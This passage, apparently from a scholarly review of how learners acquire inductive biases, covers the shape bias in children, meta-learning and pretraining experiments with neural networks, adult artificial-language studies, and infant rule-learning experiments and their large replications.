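A learner can sometimes form the general belief before knowing much about any one bag. If 22 of the 32 pairs are mixed, five are white and five are black, the learner can be fairly sure that most bags are mixed. Kemp and colleagues suggest that some abstract knowledge looks inborn only because children acquire it so quickly. Learning the general belief first would be another way for broad distinctions to precede fine ones, as they did in the networks of Saxe and colleagues, and this way requires no particular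 training procedure.

### The shape bias

By the age of two, children who hear a new name for an object tend to extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues tried to teach it early. Over about two months of play sessions, 17-month-olds learned four invented names, each for a pair of objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The children then saw an unfamiliar object with a new name and had to find another of the same kind among three choices, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture.

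The trained children chose the shape match 70% of the time, and 65% in a second experiment, where guessing would give 33%. Children of that age don't normally pass this test. They also began to use more names for ordinary objects, which suggests that the training had taught them something about names in general.

Given the same eight objects, the model of Kemp and colleagues also came to favour shape for new names. The researchers helped by specifying which features were shapes, colours and textures, and by allowing for shapes the model hadn't yet encountered. The model doesn't explain one of Smith's results. Children who played with the same pairs but never heard names for them learned to match the familiar objects by shape, but didn't extend this to new ones. In the model, a name matters only as a sign that two objects belong together. Perhaps the children who heard no names never realised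 that each pair was meant to be a kind.

A learner doesn't need explicit probabilities to acquire the bias. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained a small network to name objects by shape. It had 20 inputs each for shape, colour and texture, and 30 units in its middle layer. They tested it by presenting a new object and checking which of three others produced the most similar activity in that layer. Before training, the network picked the shape match 35% of the time. After learning from three examples of each of four categories, it did so 80% of the time, even though all the shapes in the test were new.

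Networks that worked from pictures needed more examples, such as six of each of eight categories, to reach 75%. These are still very small training sets. An earlier study used about 1,200 photographs of each of 1,000 categories and found a shape preference of 68%. The simpler network still got a lot of practice, though, because it went through its 12 objects 200 times.

Feinman and Lake also trained image-recognition networks to name objects by colour. These networks acquired a colour bias from less data than the shape bias had required. The shape bias therefore came from the categories in the training set, not from a design that favoured shape.

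Children apply the shape bias to names for solid objects, but they extend names for substances, such as a paste or a powder, by material or colour. An extended version of the marble model can also learn this distinction, by sorting categories into kinds and estimating a separate α and β for each kind. After two examples from each of two solid and two non-solid categories, it matched a new solid object by shape and a new substance by material, although Kemp and colleagues hadn't specified the number of kinds.

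### The objects that infants see

Infants don't get neatly matched pairs of objects. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of what her one-year-old son saw, and the ducks he saw were mainly a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. She worried that nobody could form a sensible idea of ducks from those examples.

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found that such experience is typical. Head cameras worn by 14 infants, aged 7 to 11 months, recorded 87 mealtimes, and the researchers counted how often each individual cup, spoon, chair or other object was in view. On average across eight categories, the object an infant saw most often made up 48% of all sightings of its category, and the top three made up 78%. Yet infants of about this age can already look towards the right picture when they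 hear a familiar name, even if the pictured object is new to them.

Ramirez and colleagues suspected that seeing the same object repeatedly might help, because a cup looks very different when it is upside down, half hidden or on the floor. They trained three image networks on small sets of pictures in which a few animals or objects supplied many of the views, and on equally large sets in which each individual appeared equally often. Every network recognised new individuals slightly better after training on the uneven sets, with both kinds of picture. The researchers have not yet tested infants this way, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of uneven frequency from that of varied views.

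The result does not necessarily contradict the marble model, which learns most about bags in general from two marbles in each, because a second marble corresponds to a second cup, not to another look at the same cup. Another look could teach an infant which changes in appearance leave an object the same, and that knowledge might carry over to other cups.

### Following instructions in an invented language

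Word learners need to know how words combine as well as which things they name. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, studied this with invented words that stood for rows of coloured circles. Four words each stood for one colour, so *dax* might mean a red circle, *wif* a green one and *lug* a blue one. Three others changed or combined what was next to them:

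- *dax fep* gives red, red, red
- *wif blicket dax* gives green, red, green
- *dax kiki lug* gives blue, red, because *kiki* reverses the order

Participants saw two demonstrations of each of three words and then carried out new instructions. The 25 people who passed the attention checks got 84.3% right while learning the words one at a time, and 76.0% when an instruction combined several. They got 72.5% right on instructions whose answers were longer than any they had studied. Standard networks trained on the same 14 examples got at most 2.5% of the new instructions right.

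In about a quarter of the mistakes, people had replaced each word with a single circle, as if *fep* were just another colour. With *kiki*, they often kept the circles in the order of the words. Lake and colleagues suspected that these errors came from biases people already had, so they ran two more experiments in which the examples allowed more than one answer.

In one experiment, participants learned that *dax* meant red and had to guess what *zup* meant. With red and blue circles available, 20 of 22 people answered with something other than red alone. This bias is called mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings. It weakened when some examples contradicted it and when people could choose from six colours instead of two. In the other experiment, 29 people saw no examples and guessed what seven instructions might mean. Seventeen gave answers that fitted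 mutual exclusivity and two further biases, which Lake and colleagues call one-to-one (each word stands for exactly one circle) and iconic concatenation (the circles follow the order of the words).

These assumptions make learning possible, because someone who treated each instruction as an indivisible whole would have no idea what to do with a new one. The same assumptions also cause errors with words like *fep*, which don't stand for a circle. The experiments show that adults have the biases before they see any data, but not where the biases came from. Adults could have learned all three from years of using English, since English words mostly have distinct meanings and people often describe events in the order they happen.

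### Learning how to learn

A network could acquire biases like these through meta-learning, in which it practises on many small learning problems instead of one large one. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this with the coloured-circle task. Training went as follows:

1. A program makes up a random set of rules. In one set *dax* might mean green and *lug* might mean "repeat twice", while in the next *dax* might be the word that repeats.
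2. The program uses the rules to produce 14 study examples and 10 new instructions.
3. The network receives the study examples together with a new instruction, and produces a row of circles.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring that row closer to the target answer.
5. The program moves on to another set of rules.

The network trained on 100,000 of these problems, called episodes. The meaning of *dax* kept changing between episodes, so the only useful thing to store in the weights was a way of working out meanings from the study examples. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network the rules that people had learned, having kept those rules out of the training set. With its weights frozen, the network could learn only in context, from the examples in its input.

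The network's weights act as a prior, which the network learns slowly over many training episodes and then applies to a few examples. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes a formal connection between this kind of training and Bayesian inference.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
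| Share of errors that swapped each word for one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with *kiki* that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The similar scores are less surprising than they look, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately replaced some of the correct answers in training with the kinds of errors people make, at about the same rates. Even so, the network's mix of errors was rather different from people's. A rule-based model with the correct rules and the same human biases predicted people's answers as well as the network did. The network predicted people's free guesses better than that model, but only after training on other participants' guesses. The comparison shows that a standard network can acquire human-like biases, but not that people acquire them this way. Lake and Baroni say that practice on so many artificial grammars isn't a realistic picture of childhood.

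Their evidence that practice improves generalisation is stronger, because it doesn't depend on copying people. In one machine-learning test, a network learns to translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions, but its training includes the new verb "jump" only on its own. An ordinary network got 99.27% of the longer commands with "jump" wrong. After practice in which the meanings of words kept changing, a network of the same design got 0.22% wrong. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that, after meta-learning, a network could combine rules on new tasks and, like people, did better when related trials came in blocks than when they were mixed.

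Researchers can also use practice problems to give a network a prior of their choice. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths took a Bayesian model with an explicit prior over formal languages, such as the language whose strings have equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s. They drew many languages from this prior and had a network practise learning them. The network could then learn new formal languages from limited data, much as the Bayesian model could. It could also learn aspects of English syntax from real sentences, a task too large for most Bayesian models. A network's early guesses can therefore reflect a prior that someone wrote down, as well as the order in which gradient descent picks up patterns.

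### Whether ordinary training is enough

Most language models are instead trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Those documents contain many regularities about words and categories, so a model might still learn overhypotheses without such practice.

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, reports that small models do not learn a general shape bias from nouns whose examples share a shape. The models were trained on sentences such as *A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing*, where *mundi* names a shape, *zeppo* a colour and *frell* a texture. All blickets had the same shape, but their colours and textures varied, and the same was true of 31 other nouns. The models always preferred the right shape word to a wrong one for nouns in the training text. For new nouns they were right 50–52% of the time, which is no better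 than guessing.

But the main test can't support that conclusion. Learners were given a new noun without an example of what it named, and asked which of two shape words was right. A learner who fully grasped the overhypothesis would know that all *zulls* share a shape, but would have no way of knowing which shape without an example. The marble model also needs to see one marble from a new bag before it can predict the rest.

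In a smaller follow-up that came closer to a fair test, Cacioli put a sentence describing a *zull* before the question. The right shape word's average rank among the model's answers improved from 5.65 to 4.28, where 1 is the top. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The model had become more likely to repeat a word it had just seen, without tying that word to *zull*. This was partly because it had never trained on the new nouns, so its internal representations of them were almost identical. The failure may therefore reflect how these models handle unfamiliar words as much as any inability to form overhypotheses.

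Larger models already trained on ordinary text can learn from new examples in two ways. Fine-tuning further adjusts the model's weights on the examples, while in-context learning puts them in the prompt. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages both ways, using between 1 and 1,024 strings. They tested whether each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every model eventually scored above 0.99 with fine-tuning. With at most 32 strings in the prompt, average scores for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

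To compare the biases of the two modes, the researchers checked whether the same strings were hard to predict in both. After a few examples they largely were, but the overlap shrank as the number of examples grew. We would expect this if pretraining gives both modes the same initial bias and the examples then make them diverge. The evidence is only indirect, because the same strings can be hard for two learners that have adopted different rules.

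Ghosh and colleagues also found that in-context learning did worst when the language used symbols that were rare in the model's pretraining data, even though the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of symbols. A person who has learned from black and white marbles that each bag holds only one colour can apply the idea to a green marble. The models' bias during in-context learning seems more closely tied to familiar symbols.

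A more direct approach is to change a model's early training and see what it learns later. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on strings of brackets before training them on English. In the most useful bracket language, every opening bracket has a closing partner but the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. A billion-parameter model that started this way matched the final performance of one trained only on English, using 33% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.

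In tests on a smaller model, starting with brackets also improved judgements of grammar, such as preferring *Only Bill would ever complain* to *Even Bill would ever complain*, while starting with an equal amount of extra English did not. The benefit didn't come from just any early training, since starting with random strings made the model worse at English. Training on brackets for too long also did harm. Bracket strings contain no English words, so whatever carried over must have been more abstract than vocabulary. Hu and colleagues found that parts of the network formed during the bracket stage remained important for English grammar. But their models still needed over a billion tokens, so the experiment shows that early experience can change a network's bias, not that it makes learning from a handful of examples possible.

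### Who chooses the earlier tasks?

If children learn a bias towards shape from their first nouns, something must have led them to draw that lesson rather than another. Ebtekar and colleagues give a counting argument that a learner needs some initial bias to learn anything from earlier problems. Kemp and colleagues accept that this also applies to learning overhypotheses. Their model can learn α and β only because they gave it a prior over those numbers.

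Proponents of this view reply that a model's top-level assumptions can be much weaker than the bias it learns. Their prior treated every value of β as equally likely and expected α to be around 1, so after one black marble the model gave a 75% chance that the next marble from the same bag would be black. After the model had seen twenty bags, that figure rose to 99%. Changing the prior on α made little difference to the overall pattern of results. Building the final bias directly into the model would require a far more complicated prior.

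The objection has more force when a researcher picks the training tasks. Feinman and Lake's networks learned whichever bias suited their training categories. Lake and Baroni drew their practice problems from the same general family as the test, and their network's skills didn't extend far beyond what it had practised. Practice with changing word meanings nearly eliminated its errors with new words on the commands that included "jump", but it still got every command wrong when the answer had to be longer than any in training. The choice of practice problems therefore explains much of the network's success.

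A bias learned from one kind of data can also hurt performance on another. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let training on one kind of text shape two of the curves that a network's units use to transform their inputs. They then froze these curves and used them in new networks trained from scratch. Only 128 numbers were carried over from the old networks. On all seven datasets, networks did better with curves tuned to their own kind of data. Curves from ordinary English also worked well for computer code. Curves from mathematics questions made networks worse than standard ones at both English and code, and most didn't help with other types of mathematics question. Teney and colleagues show that a general-purpose learner gives up some performance on each kind of data, though they don't dispute Goldblum and colleagues'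 point that one such learner can do well on most real data.

Children's earlier tasks differ in that no theorist chose them. Researchers can record what infants see, as the head-camera study did, and count how many early nouns each name things that share a shape (most do). They can also change a child's experience and see whether the bias changes, as Smith and colleagues did with four invented names. Tracing the shape bias to earlier experience therefore gives researchers a question that experiments can answer.

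Tracing a bias to earlier experience is harder in adults, who have had decades of it that nobody recorded. The English speakers who learned Linzen and Gallagher's invented words already knew thousands of real ones, and were used to past-tense endings whose pronunciation depends on voicing. If they readily extended a pattern to a new voiced consonant, they may have learned from English that voicing is the kind of feature that sound patterns depend on. Testing infants, or adults whose language makes less use of voicing, would better show whether that expectation has to be learned.

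## Do people start broad? Experiments with small artificial languages

In their voicing experiment, Linzen and Gallagher held back one of six consonants and tested 285 English-speaking adults recruited online. Each person heard 5, 10, 20 or 40 words and then judged six new ones.

After hearing only five words, each starting with a different consonant, people accepted the held-back consonant more often than one with the wrong voicing (p < 0.001). They showed no reliable preference for the five consonants they had heard over the held-back one (p = 0.33). The Bayes factor was 10.6 in favour of no difference, so someone who was initially 50% sure that there was no difference should end up about 91% sure.

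People who heard 10 words preferred the consonants they had heard (p = 0.004). This preference fell short of significance in the 20-word group (p = 0.08) and was clear in the 40-word group (p < 0.001). People still preferred the held-back consonant to one with the wrong voicing. This second preference wasn't significant in the 10-word group (p = 0.11), but its size didn't differ reliably between groups. The uneven results between groups are probably noise, since each person judged only two words of each kind.

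### Repeated consonants

In the first experiment, every consonant that people had heard also fitted the pattern, so the effects of familiarity and fit could not be fully distinguished. The second experiment, on the language with repeated consonants, separated them. Its 280 adults heard words with eight pairs of consonants. Four pairs repeated a consonant, as in *pipa* and *nuni*, and four combined two different ones, as in *kesa* and *sami*. Each training set had one word for each pair. A test word could have a heard pair or a new one, and either kind could repeat a consonant or not.

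Linzen and Gallagher had the usual groups, which heard one, two, four or eight sets, and later added a group of 70 people who heard 16 sets, or 128 words. The table shows the share of test words that people accepted in the groups with the least and most training.

| Test words | After 1 set | After 16 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Heard pair, repeated consonant | 73% | 92% |
| New pair, repeated consonant | 71% | 79% |
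| Heard pair, different consonants | 61% | 89% |
| New pair, different consonants | 64% | 67% |

After one set, people favoured repetition, and whether they had heard a particular pair before had no measurable effect (the Bayes factor for no effect was 33.2). After 16 sets, the gap between heard and new repeated pairs had grown from 2 points to 13.

However, acceptance of new repeated pairs rose from 71% to 79%, although only [p], [g], [n] and the first sound of *ship* had been repeated in training. People with more training said yes more often in general, which could hide a loss of confidence in the new pairs. But people also accepted new repeated pairs more often than new pairs of different consonants, by 7 percentage points after one set and 12 after 16. The experiment supports the view that people generalise broadly early on and increasingly prefer familiar items, but it provides no evidence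 that they became less willing to generalise.

People may start broad because they hear more examples of the general pattern, rather than because they prefer general rules. Each set contained four words with a repeated consonant but only one with a particular pair of different consonants, such as [k] followed by [s]. After two sets, people had heard eight examples of repetition and two of each particular pair, yet they accepted new words with a heard pair of different consonants about as often as words with a new repeated pair. They may therefore have learned the particular pairs faster per example.

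The control experiment produced a more surprising result. Its 70 participants, who heard eight different pairs and no repetitions, showed no preference for repetition afterwards, as expected if the main group's preference came from training. (One could object that people naturally like repetition and that its absence from the control words cancelled this out. But the eight consonants make 64 possible pairs, of which only eight are repetitions. Eight random pairs would include no repetition about a third of the time, which is weak evidence against it. They would include four or more only about 1% of the time.)

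Surprisingly, people in the control group strongly preferred pairs they had heard, even though they had heard each pair only once. People in the main experiment had shown no such preference after the same number of words. Linzen and Gallagher suggest that a broad pattern may distract people from narrower ones. If so, starting broad isn't a fixed first stage of learning, since people can learn specific pairs from eight words when there is no obvious general pattern to notice.

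### Generalising from a single sound

To test the minimal generalisation learner's prediction about single sounds, Linzen and Gallagher gave 441 adults six words beginning with [w], [l] or the first sound of *yes*. One group heard only these words. A second group also heard two words beginning with the same voiceless stop, such as *kami* and *kamu*, and a third heard two words beginning with different voiceless stops, such as *kami* and *tamu*. Everyone then judged new words beginning with [p], [t], [k], [z] or [ð].

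People who had heard a single voiceless stop preferred the other two to [z] and [ð] (p = 0.04). The group that heard no stops slightly preferred [z] and [ð], so English alone doesn't explain the result. But most of the effect came from people who had heard [k], with no clear effect after [p] or [t]. The effect didn't differ significantly between the three consonants, and it was small overall, so Linzen and Gallagher call the result mixed. It is weak evidence against the minimal generalisation learner.

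The same experiment suggests that people generalise more readily within some classes of sounds than others. Two words with a voiceless stop influenced people's choices more than six words with [w], [l] and *y*, which are voiced and might have led people to choose [z] and [ð]. English has three voiceless stops and ten or more voiced consonants, so people may prefer to generalise within small classes. They may also prefer sounds that differ in fewer features from the ones they heard.

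Other tasks have produced less generalisation. In a 2014 study of slips of the tongue by Gareth Gaskell and colleagues, people extended a sound pattern to new sounds only if they slept between training and test. Two studies by Sharon Peperkamp and colleagues, in which the pattern governed how words changed form, found no generalisation to new sounds. Asking people whether a word could belong to a language may encourage them to accept more words. The training words may also have encouraged generalisation, because every opening consonant was equally common. Real languages use some sounds far more than others, which could make a broad pattern harder to spot.

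### Three models and one learning curve

Linzen and O'Donnell built a Bayesian model to explain why people learn the broad pattern first. The model treats a language as a mixture of templates. One template might be "voiced consonant, vowel, consonant, vowel", while another might require the first consonant to be [b]. Given some words, the model estimates how many templates there are, what they contain and which one produced each word.

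The model favours a small number of templates because of the way it assigns words to them. A new word joins an existing template with a probability proportional to the number of words already there. It starts a new template with a probability proportional to a number called α. If α is 1, the chance that five words all share one template is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

and the chance that they start five separate templates is

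1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/120

Before it takes any sounds into account, the model therefore gives a single template 24 times the probability of five separate ones. (In the simulations, the model estimated α from the data.) A template for all voiced consonants can cover the five words in the first experiment, so the model tends to choose it. As more words without the sixth consonant are added, several specific templates come to predict the data better than the single one.

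To get yes-or-no answers, Linzen and O'Donnell drew ten samples from what the model had learned and counted a test word as accepted if its opening consonant was among them. If the model has converged on one voiced template, each of the six voiced consonants has a probability of 1/6 and so appears at least once in ten draws 84% of the time, whether or not it occurred in training. Because people also respond to features that the model leaves out, such as a word's length, they then halved the distance between each result and 100%, which turns 84% into 92%.

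After one set, the model behaved like the people in both experiments. It separated words that fit the pattern from words that did not, but it did not separate heard words from unheard ones. With more sets, its generalisation narrowed too quickly. In the experiment on voicing, it generalised less after eight sets than after four. In the experiment on repetition, it had stopped generalising by the eighth set, while people still generalised after 16.

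They also simulated the voicing experiment with a maximum-entropy model, a type of model common in research on sound patterns. It gives every class of sounds a weight, and a sound's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of the weights of its classes. Hearing [b] raises the weights for stops and voiced consonants, which makes [d] more probable too. But it also raises the weight for consonants made with the lips and the weight for [b] itself, neither of which applies to [d]. A heard sound therefore becomes more probable than an unheard one straight away.

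How quickly this happens depends on a setting that limits how far the weights can move from zero. With a tight limit, the model had learned very little after one set. With looser limits, it soon preferred heard consonants to unheard ones. No setting tested reproduced the stage where people accept both kinds equally, and generalisation faded with more training, especially under the loosest limit. A different penalty that keeps most weights at exactly zero might come closer to people's behaviour.

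The minimal generalisation learner has the opposite strengths. It reserves a fixed amount of probability for sounds that don't appear in its training words, so it keeps generalising however many words it is trained on. But it builds classes out of particular sounds, and in its plain form it should rate words with familiar sounds higher from the start. This can be fixed by waiting until the learner has enough examples before using rules about individual sounds to rate words, while still using those rules to form broader ones. In simulations from 2014, Linzen and Gallagher found that a version of the learner could match people in some circumstances.

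| | Heard and unheard sounds equal after one set | Keeps generalising after many sets |
|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | Yes, up to 16 sets |
| Mixture model | Yes | No |
| Maximum-entropy model | No | Weakens |
| Minimal generalisation learner | Only with an added threshold | Yes |

People presumably do narrow what they accept eventually. English speakers have heard many words that end in [f] or [z] but don't accept words that end in [h], so they must have noticed its absence at some point. The mixture model is therefore probably right that people use indirect negative evidence but wrong about how soon they act on it. Testing people after hundreds of sets would show whether they ever narrow what they accept in this task.

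All of these models represent classes or rules explicitly, but the experiments don't show that people do. Someone could instead compare each new word with remembered ones and accept it if it is similar enough. This would explain the results on repetition only if words could count as similar because they share an abstract pattern, as *keku* and *pipa* do despite having no sounds in common. Linzen and Gallagher point out that a similarity model that recognises such patterns is hard to distinguish from one with rules.

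### Infants and the syllable *di*

Adults bring decades of English to the task, so it is useful to know whether infants also start broad. In a 2012 study by Cristia and Peperkamp, six-month-olds heard 54 words from a language much like the one in Linzen and Gallagher's first experiment. They then looked longer for new consonants with the right voicing than for ones with the wrong voicing, but didn't distinguish new consonants with the right voicing from ones they had heard. Adults made the same distinctions after five words, but the study doesn't show how quickly the infants began to make them.

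The most influential infant experiments used strings of three syllables. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of strings with the pattern ABB, such as *ga ti ti*, or ABA, such as *ga ti ga*. The infants then heard strings of new syllables, such as *wo fe fe* and *wo fe wo*. A light flashed to one side, and a string played from that side for as long as the infant looked there. Fifteen of the 16 infants in the first experiment listened longer to the pattern they hadn't been trained on, which suggested that they had learned something more abstract than the syllables.

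The 16 training strings in these experiments varied a lot. Gerken (2005), in *Decisions, decisions*, asked what infants learn from a less varied subset. She trained one group of nine-month-olds on *leledi*, *wiwije*, *jijili* and *dedewe*, which share only the pattern AAB. Another group heard *leledi*, *wiwidi*, *jijidi* and *dededi*, which also share the ending *di*. Half of the infants in each group heard ABA versions instead, such as *ledile*. Both groups could then listen to AAB and ABA strings made of new syllables, such as *kokoba* and *kobako*. A third group trained on the *di* strings, but its test strings also contained *di*, as in *kokodi* and *kodiko*.

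| Training strings | Test strings | Listening time, trained pattern | Listening time, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | All new syllables | 13.5 s | 10.1 s |
| All with *di* | All new syllables | 10.7 s | 10.2 s |
| All with *di* | New syllables and *di* | 9.3 s | 6.3 s |

Infants who heard varied strings told the two patterns apart. Those who heard *di* in every string did so only when the test strings had *di* too. Gerken concluded that this second group had learned a narrow pattern involving *di* rather than the broader one. The size principle predicts this, because if the last syllable were chosen at random from the four that Marcus used, all four strings would end in *di* only once in 256 times. The Subset Principle also predicts it, because the AAB strings that end in *di* are a subset of all AAB strings.

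The contrast between the first two groups could be partly chance. One group showed a significant difference in listening time and the other didn't, but a direct comparison of the groups was not significant (p = 0.11), and each group had only 16 infants.

*Infants use rational decision criteria for choosing among models of their input* (Gerken, 2010) reports a follow-up in which nine-month-olds heard the same two minutes of *di* strings, except that three of the last five strings had other endings. The AAB group, for example, finished with *wiwije*, *jijidi*, *dedewe*, *jijili* and *wiwidi*. These infants listened longer to new strings with the trained pattern, even though those strings contained no familiar syllables. Their results differed significantly from those of the earlier group that heard only *di* strings.

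To check whether the infants had forgotten everything but the last few strings, Gerken played another group two minutes of Andean music followed by the same five strings. These infants showed no detectable generalisation, so the earlier *di* strings must have contributed something. She suggests that the infants had been considering both patterns, and that the three counterexamples led them to favour one. She also notes that infants might consider one pattern at a time and switch when it fails.

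But a cautious learner that had never considered the broad pattern would also widen its rule after hearing *wiwije*, so this experiment can't show that infants started with the broad pattern. The test with the group that heard only five strings comes closer to showing whether infants start broad, and it found no evidence that they do. However, those 18 infants heard a few seconds of speech and may have learned something too weak for the method to detect.

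### Learning from four words

Gerken and Knight (2015), in *Infants generalize from just (the right) four words*, found generalisation from even less speech in 11-month-olds. After a minute and a half of music, infants heard four words in about four and a half seconds. In one condition the words were *pota*, *tapa*, *biza* and *deva*. The two consonants in each word are either both voiced or both voiceless, and no two words have the same consonants in the same order. In another condition, *dova*, *pota*, *pata* and *dava* fit the same pattern, but each pair of consonants occurs twice. In a third, *pota*, *pata*, *pita* and *peta* all share [p] and [t]. (Half the infants in each condition learned a similar pattern based on where in the mouth a speaker makes the consonants.)

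| Consonants in the four words | Listening time, fits pattern | Listening time, breaks pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Four different pairs | 6.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Two pairs, each heard twice | 7.5 s | 6.5 s |
| The same pair every time | 6.8 s | 6.5 s |

The first two groups told the test words apart, and the third didn't. A learner who hears only [p] and [t] has good reason to prefer a rule about those two sounds, so the third result resembles the one with *di*. But the test words couldn't show whether the infants had learned that narrow rule or nothing at all.

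The two positive results also go in opposite directions. Infants who heard four different pairs listened longer to words that broke the pattern, while those who heard two pairs listened longer to words that fitted it. Gerken and Knight explain this with a common idea in infant research, that infants prefer familiar things while they are learning and new things once they have learned. The idea is reasonable, but it lets a difference in either direction count as success, so an experimenter who doesn't predict the direction in advance has twice as many ways to find an effect.

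### Large replications find no effect

Gerken reports in a footnote to her first paper that a pilot study with seven-month-olds, using all 16 of Marcus's strings, failed to reproduce his original finding for AAB and ABB. Her infants also preferred the familiar pattern, whereas his had preferred the new one.

*Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated one of the 1999 experiments as closely as possible, using the original recordings and testing 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants listened to the trained pattern for 6.52 seconds on average and the other pattern for 6.60 seconds. The Bayes factor was about 3 in favour of no effect, which is moderate evidence. The recordings contain English sounds that may have been unfamiliar to Dutch infants, and two of the laboratories had technical problems.

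*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that followed, analysed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. The team recorded new syllables suited to many languages and made sure that the A and B syllables in a string never shared a consonant or vowel. The Bayes factor was about 30 in favour of no effect, and only one of 31 samples showed a significant difference. Age, method and exposure to several languages had no detectable influence on the result, and neither did limiting the analysis to the first four test trials. One laboratory accidentally played the training strings for four minutes instead of two, and its infants showed no effect either.

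One of the laboratories tested its infants again about six months later. In *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?* (Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues, 2026), the 74 infants with usable data at the second visit, now 11 to 18 months old, still showed no preference. An infant's score at the first visit also barely predicted the score at the second. Wagner and colleagues suggest that infants may not reliably learn such patterns from short streams of isolated syllables, or may learn them without showing it in how long they listen.

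An earlier analysis of 91 published and unpublished studies by Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues found a modest average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the 1999 experiments. Small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, and Rabagliati's team found signs of this. The newer studies are much better evidence about the basic effect.

Neither replication directly tests Gerken's claims, since neither varied the training strings as she did. But her experiments used the same kind of measure, with 16 to 18 infants per group. The claim that infants *chose* the narrow pattern holds only if they could have learned the broad one. If most infants don't learn AAB from two minutes of speech, the group that heard *di* every time may have failed on new syllables for that reason alone. This is less of a problem for the finding that they noticed *di*,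 because an infant only has to remember where a familiar syllable belongs to tell *kokodi* from *kodiko*.

### Narrow or just noticeable?

Ansgar Endress had already raised a related objection on theoretical grounds. His *Bayesian learning and the psychology of rule induction* (2013) examined a Bayesian model by Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum that accounts for many of the infant results through a preference for more specific rules. Endress tested the model's assumptions against the published results and his own new experiments. As in his later objection to simplicity, he favours an explanation based on ease of processing, and the pattern that is easiest to notice may or may not be the most specific.

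*Learning multiple rules simultaneously* makes the point by counting. Eight syllables can form 512 strings of three. Of these, 64 end in *di*, because the first two syllables can be anything, and 64 begin with a repeated syllable, because the repeated syllable and the last one can each be anything. The two patterns are equally narrow, so the size principle gives no reason to prefer either. But noticing *di* requires recognising only one syllable, while noticing a repetition requires comparing two. Endress's account therefore predicts that *di* will stand out more.

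A Bayesian can answer that infants learned the combination of a repeated syllable followed by *di*. Only eight of the 512 strings fit it, so the size principle strongly favours it over repetition alone. Gerken's 2010 paper describes the narrow pattern this way. Her test strings can't show whether infants learned the combination or only the final *di*, because *kokodi* and *kodiko* differ both in the position of *di* and in whether the first two syllables match. Strings such as *kopodi*, which end in *di* without a repetition, would help to separate these explanations.

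Frank (2013) replied to Endress in *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater*. He prefers to call such models "probabilistic", since their main virtue is combining different tasks, representations and constraints in one framework. On this view, a modeller can account for how easy *di* is to notice by giving it a higher prior. That is a fair defence of the framework, but it weakens the infant data as evidence for the size principle, because if a high prior for *di* can explain the result, so can salience without any counting of possible strings.

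In three experiments by Durvasula and Liter, adults heard words that fitted several sound patterns of differing complexity. They kept track of more than one pattern at once, but they learned the simplest ones that fitted the words. Adding conditions to a pattern makes it both more complex and narrower, so these adults didn't learn the narrower patterns that the size principle would eventually favour. This agrees with Linzen and Gallagher's experiments, in which people generalised broadly at first, and it doesn't rely on measuring how long infants look at a light.

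### Reconciling adults and infants

Adults accepted a consonant they had never heard, while Gerken's infants apparently did not generalise beyond *di*. Cristia and Peperkamp's six-month-olds behaved like adults when they heard a similar language, so age is probably not the main reason for this difference, and the materials may matter more.

Adults would have had to learn a list of five sounds to exclude the missing consonant, whereas infants needed only one syllable to stick to *di*. The infants also had stronger evidence for the narrow pattern. Each word in the adults' task favoured the five-consonant rule by only 6 to 5, or about 2.5 to 1 after five words. Each different *di* string favoured the narrow pattern by 4 to 1, or 256 to 1 after four strings, because there were four possible last syllables. A single learner that weighs simplicity against fit could therefore be broad in one task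 and narrow in the other. It would also generalise from Gerken's varied strings, where the only narrow alternative is to memorise all four.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. Linzen and Gallagher tested some adults after five words, but Gerken tested the *di* groups only after two minutes of repetition, so the infants could have started broad and narrowed before they were tested. A 2015 study by Gerken and colleagues, which Linzen and Gallagher describe, gives this some support, because nine-month-olds who heard only *leledi*, a few times over, later preferred new words with a similar repeated syllable. But a 2008 study by Gerken and Alex Bollt found that infants needed three different examples before they generalised to a new one, which fits the narrow-first view.

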